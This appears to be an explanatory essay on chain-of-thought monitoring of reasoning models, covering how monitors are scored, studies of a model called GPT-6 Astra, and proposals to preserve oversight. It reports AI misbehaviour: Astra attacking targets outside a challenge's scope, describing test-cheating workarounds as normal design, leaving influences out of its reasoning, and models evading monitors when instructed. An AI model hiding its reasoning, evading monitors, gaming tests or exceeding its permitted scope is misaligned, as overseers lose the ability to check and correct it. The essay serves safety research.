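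A model that needs written reasoning to complete a task can still leave some of its reasoning out of the trace. An agent that is moving a company's files to an outside server may need hundreds of written steps to work out the commands, but those steps could be identical to the ones for an authorised backup. Korbak and colleagues accept that a trace might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden. Such omissions occurred in the faithfulness experiments, where hints changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

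Whether a hidden motive appears in the reasoning trace probably depends on how often the model has to use it. If the model needs it only once, to choose between two plans, a single pass may be enough. If the model has to weigh each option in a long task against both the official goal and the hidden one, that comparison becomes part of the serial work and is harder to keep out of the text. The model's need to reason in text therefore gives more protection against long, adaptive schemes than against a single biased choice followed by honest work.

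A reader of a reasoning trace can sometimes infer a problem even if the model never states its motive. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In a set of runs more likely to bring out this behaviour, Astra discussed what was in scope in its reasoning every time, so a monitor could have seen that it had considered the limits before crossing them. But Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell how far the result would apply to real targets.

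### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises a study by Guan and colleagues, who built 13 evaluations with a total of 24 test environments. In each, one model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did. The researchers compare the monitor's answer with what actually happened. There are three kinds of test:

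- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
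- In an outcome-property test, researchers can reliably check something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score is the monitor's true-positive rate multiplied by its true-negative rate. The true-positive rate is how often the monitor detects the property when it is present, and the true-negative rate is how often it clears a case when the property is absent. A monitor that detects 90% of the cases with the property and clears 80% of those without it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers call the score g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates.

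Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from getting a good score by flagging everything. The table shows four imaginary monitors applied to 100,000 runs, 100 of which involve misbehaviour.

| Monitor | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Score | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every run | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flags half at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50 | 49,950 |
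| Sensitive | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 90 | 19,980 |
| Cautious | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 72 | 0 |

The sensitive and cautious monitors have the same score but would suit different uses. If a flag pages an engineer, nearly 20,000 false alarms would make the sensitive monitor unusable. Korbak and colleagues note that a high rate of false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only makes the agent try the step again.

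Misbehaviour may be even rarer in practice than in this example. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, or in 0.06% of tasks. Rare misbehaviour also makes the tests less precise. OpenAI leaves out outcome-property test results with fewer than three positive cases, but three is still very few. In one environment, it traced most of the difference between two models to two missed cases.

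### Longer reasoning and larger models

Guan and colleagues found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable in late 2025. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. One clear exception was a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users to please them, where monitorability was very low.

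Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A longer trace gives the monitor more evidence and may contain more of the reasoning that produced the answer. Monitors also improved when they had more time to reason, and they improved faster when they could read the monitored model's chain of thought.

To study the effect of model size, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that were about equally capable. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability from using the smaller model a monitorability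 tax.

This result fits the view that larger models do more of their work inside the network and less in the text, as experiments by Lanham and colleagues also suggested. But the OpenAI team trained only one model of each size, and the medium-sized model did not follow the trend, so the exact relationship is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning did not seem to reduce monitorability much. Across two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. OpenAI warned that this might not hold for much larger runs.

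The researchers also asked models follow-up questions about their work, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". The monitor improved most when it could read the reasoning a model wrote before replying, and less when it saw only the reply, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, Astra's system card reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI used the same set of tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. For most reasoning lengths, Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the gap was smaller for longer chains.

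Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to need written reasoning less and to be less likely to produce it. When the researchers compared long chains of similar length, the gap was small in three of the environments.

Two environments, one involving patients' opinions about their health and the other destructive actions, did not fit this pattern. The researchers' changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning, even when long, offered what looked like an independent justification. More text would not fix this, because the reasoning leaves out the influence of those changes. On a set of coding tasks that no model could solve honestly, Astra also tended to describe its workaround as normal program design, while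 GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as getting around the rules. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate.

Monitors given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In two environments this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In others, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors given everything, the kind OpenAI uses in its products, still did worse with Astra at most lengths.

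### Control over the chain of thought

CoT controllability matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor. OpenAI's test, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented low scores on this test as reassuring. Astra's results made that finding out of date within six months. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In AISI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Astra 93%.

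In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. Recalling one name requires little or no written reasoning, so the example shows that Astra can write about something unrelated while doing a task it can do in one pass. It does not show that Astra could do the same on a task that requires long reasoning.

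In a separate test with harder problems, OpenAI checked whether Astra could hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It gave Astra mathematics problems that normally took the model 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while doing a programming task. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot hide complex reasoning this way.

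This is the best direct evidence for the argument from necessity in a current model, since Astra can easily control text it doesn't need but could not conceal work it had to write out. The test favoured the monitor, though, because OpenAI had told it to look for irrelevant mathematics, while a monitor in everyday use has to watch for many kinds of misbehaviour at once.

When OpenAI and AISI instructed models to evade monitors in tests, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, although success depended heavily on the task and on what the monitor could see. These tests don't measure how often a model would try to evade monitors without being told to. OpenAI's alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That reduces the expected harm, but it also makes developers depend more on alignment when they are less able to check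 it.

### The UK institute's findings

AISI had expected something like this. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. They drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit groups. AISI then tracked the properties that make models monitorable in its tests of new models. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening.

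The clearest change was the jump in Astra's no-CoT time horizon. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. According to 凤凰网科技, they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, and AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but has seen no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

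Models have the most difficulty controlling long reasoning traces, which fits the structural argument. Long tasks produce long traces, and these are also the traces a model is most likely to need. Monitoring is therefore weakest on short or moderate tasks, which a capable model can increasingly do without writing out its reasoning.

AISI's earlier tests of Astra, included in the system card, also found that its reasoning is compressed and contains more unclear phrases than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although people can generally follow it. AISI had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read later in a long task. Outside users receive summaries instead of the raw reasoning, and in long simulated cyber tasks up to 80% of these summaries were missing, so an outside monitor could fail because it had nothing to read.

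AISI did not have time to test monitoring of Astra in agent tasks before the release, so in September it made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

### Capability or design

OpenAI thinks the decline comes mainly from greater capability. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

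That statement about architecture covers only controllability, so it leaves open whether architecture contributed to Astra's jump in reasoning without text. Redwood Research argues that designs with hidden recurrence could very quickly make models much harder to monitor. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt called Astra's apparent ability to solve hard competition problems without writing out any reasoning "extremely concerning".

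Capability and design are also hard to separate, because developers choose how to make a model more capable. They can use more computation on a larger network, which computes more per token, or on longer written reasoning. Guan and colleagues showed that these choices can produce similarly capable models that differ in monitorability. Developers can also limit the length of reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that such limits encourage models to reason less in text. Since most of Astra's decline came from shorter chains, the cause could be a smarter network that needs fewer words, training that favours short reasoning, or both.

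Both sides could be right about different parts of the trend. General improvement would explain a steady decline across companies, while a design change could explain a sudden drop in one model. Restricting architectures will only slow the decline if OpenAI is right, but if its critics are right, developers could avoid much of it by accepting a somewhat slower or more expensive model. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholar Winter (2026) sides with the critics on policy, arguing that progress in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems.

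### Publishing the results

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results in their system cards and to use them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. Results for tasks done without written steps are especially useful because they show roughly which tasks a model needs written steps for and which it writes steps for only out of habit.

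Outsiders cannot easily check these results because OpenAI has no plans to let users switch off Astra's reasoning. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to report regularly on how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, with outside verification. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office a report when a model enters the market. The report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Those samples would do little to help judge work that a model did without writing it down.

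Publishing results makes a model easier to monitor only if it affects what the developer does next. OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, and that it will explain its approach later. OpenAI would find it harder to move that limit after a disappointing result if outsiders already knew what it was.

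### Limiting hidden depth

Limiting opaque serial depth is the most direct way to preserve the structural argument. It would rule out designs that replace long written reasoning with long chains of vectors.

A limit on depth would not stop a network from learning, through better pretraining, to use its existing depth more fully. It also would not stop a model from leaving out motives that it can omit from its text. A limit is therefore better at preventing a sudden loss of monitorability than at stopping a gradual decline.

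Such a limit is difficult to keep because a company that gives up a faster or more capable design falls behind competitors that use one. Pachocki said in September that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Preventing it would require other companies to accept similar limits.

### Training models to write informative reasoning

Developers could also train models to write more useful reasoning. In 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed rewarding reasoning that carries more information about what the model then does. Conditional mutual information measures this as I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C), where X is the prompt, C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H is the uncertainty about Y that remains once the terms after the bar are known.

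Suppose a coding agent given a certain prompt cheats on its tests half the time, so someone who knows only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will cheat. Reasoning that always distinguishes the two cases provides one bit of information. If the agent writes the same text whether or not it cheats, the reasoning provides none, and no monitor that reads only the prompt and the reasoning can do better than chance. The monitor must also be able to interpret the reasoning, because the agent could signal that it will cheat by a choice of words that no monitor understands.

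Most researchers are wary of rewarding the chain of thought directly. A model that loses reward for writing about cheating may go on cheating and stop writing about it. Rewarding the chain of thought for being informative is less likely to cause this, since openly admitting to cheating gets as much reward as planning to do the task honestly. But it still gives the model a reason to write for whoever scores the text, and a habit of admitting the kinds of cheating that occur in training may not extend to other kinds.

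Some loss of monitorability might be worth accepting. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an association of leading AI companies, notes that process supervision, which trains the reasoning steps themselves, might improve safety even if it makes the text less revealing. Korbak and colleagues make a similar exception for a method that greatly improves alignment but slightly reduces monitorability. But less revealing text would make it harder for developers to confirm that alignment had improved.

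### Reading actions and activations

Monitors that read actions do not depend on where a model does its reasoning. OpenAI now applies misalignment monitoring to all use of Astra that involves tools, inside the company and by customers. This is probably the best protection against destructive acts that leave clear evidence, but it is much weaker against sandbagging and subtle sabotage, where the action could be an honest mistake.

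Monitors could also read activations, the internal vectors a model computes with, which carry the work it doesn't write out. Developers have started to use simple probes of activations in some products, but more advanced tools are still mostly experimental. In principle, activations are informative in all three cases, even when a model reasons through a series of steps without writing them down. But a probe detects only what researchers have trained it to find, and one that seems to detect a decision the model has made may only be detecting the next word it is about to write.

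OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from Astra's results that developers need ways to check alignment besides reading the chain of thought. OpenAI is studying activation monitoring and training models to confess to misbehaviour, but is unsure whether these will preserve its ability to monitor more capable models. In the meantime, a developer can accept the monitorability tax on high-stakes tasks by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length. This makes sense if the smaller model can do the task and missing an act of sabotage would be far worse than spending more on computation.
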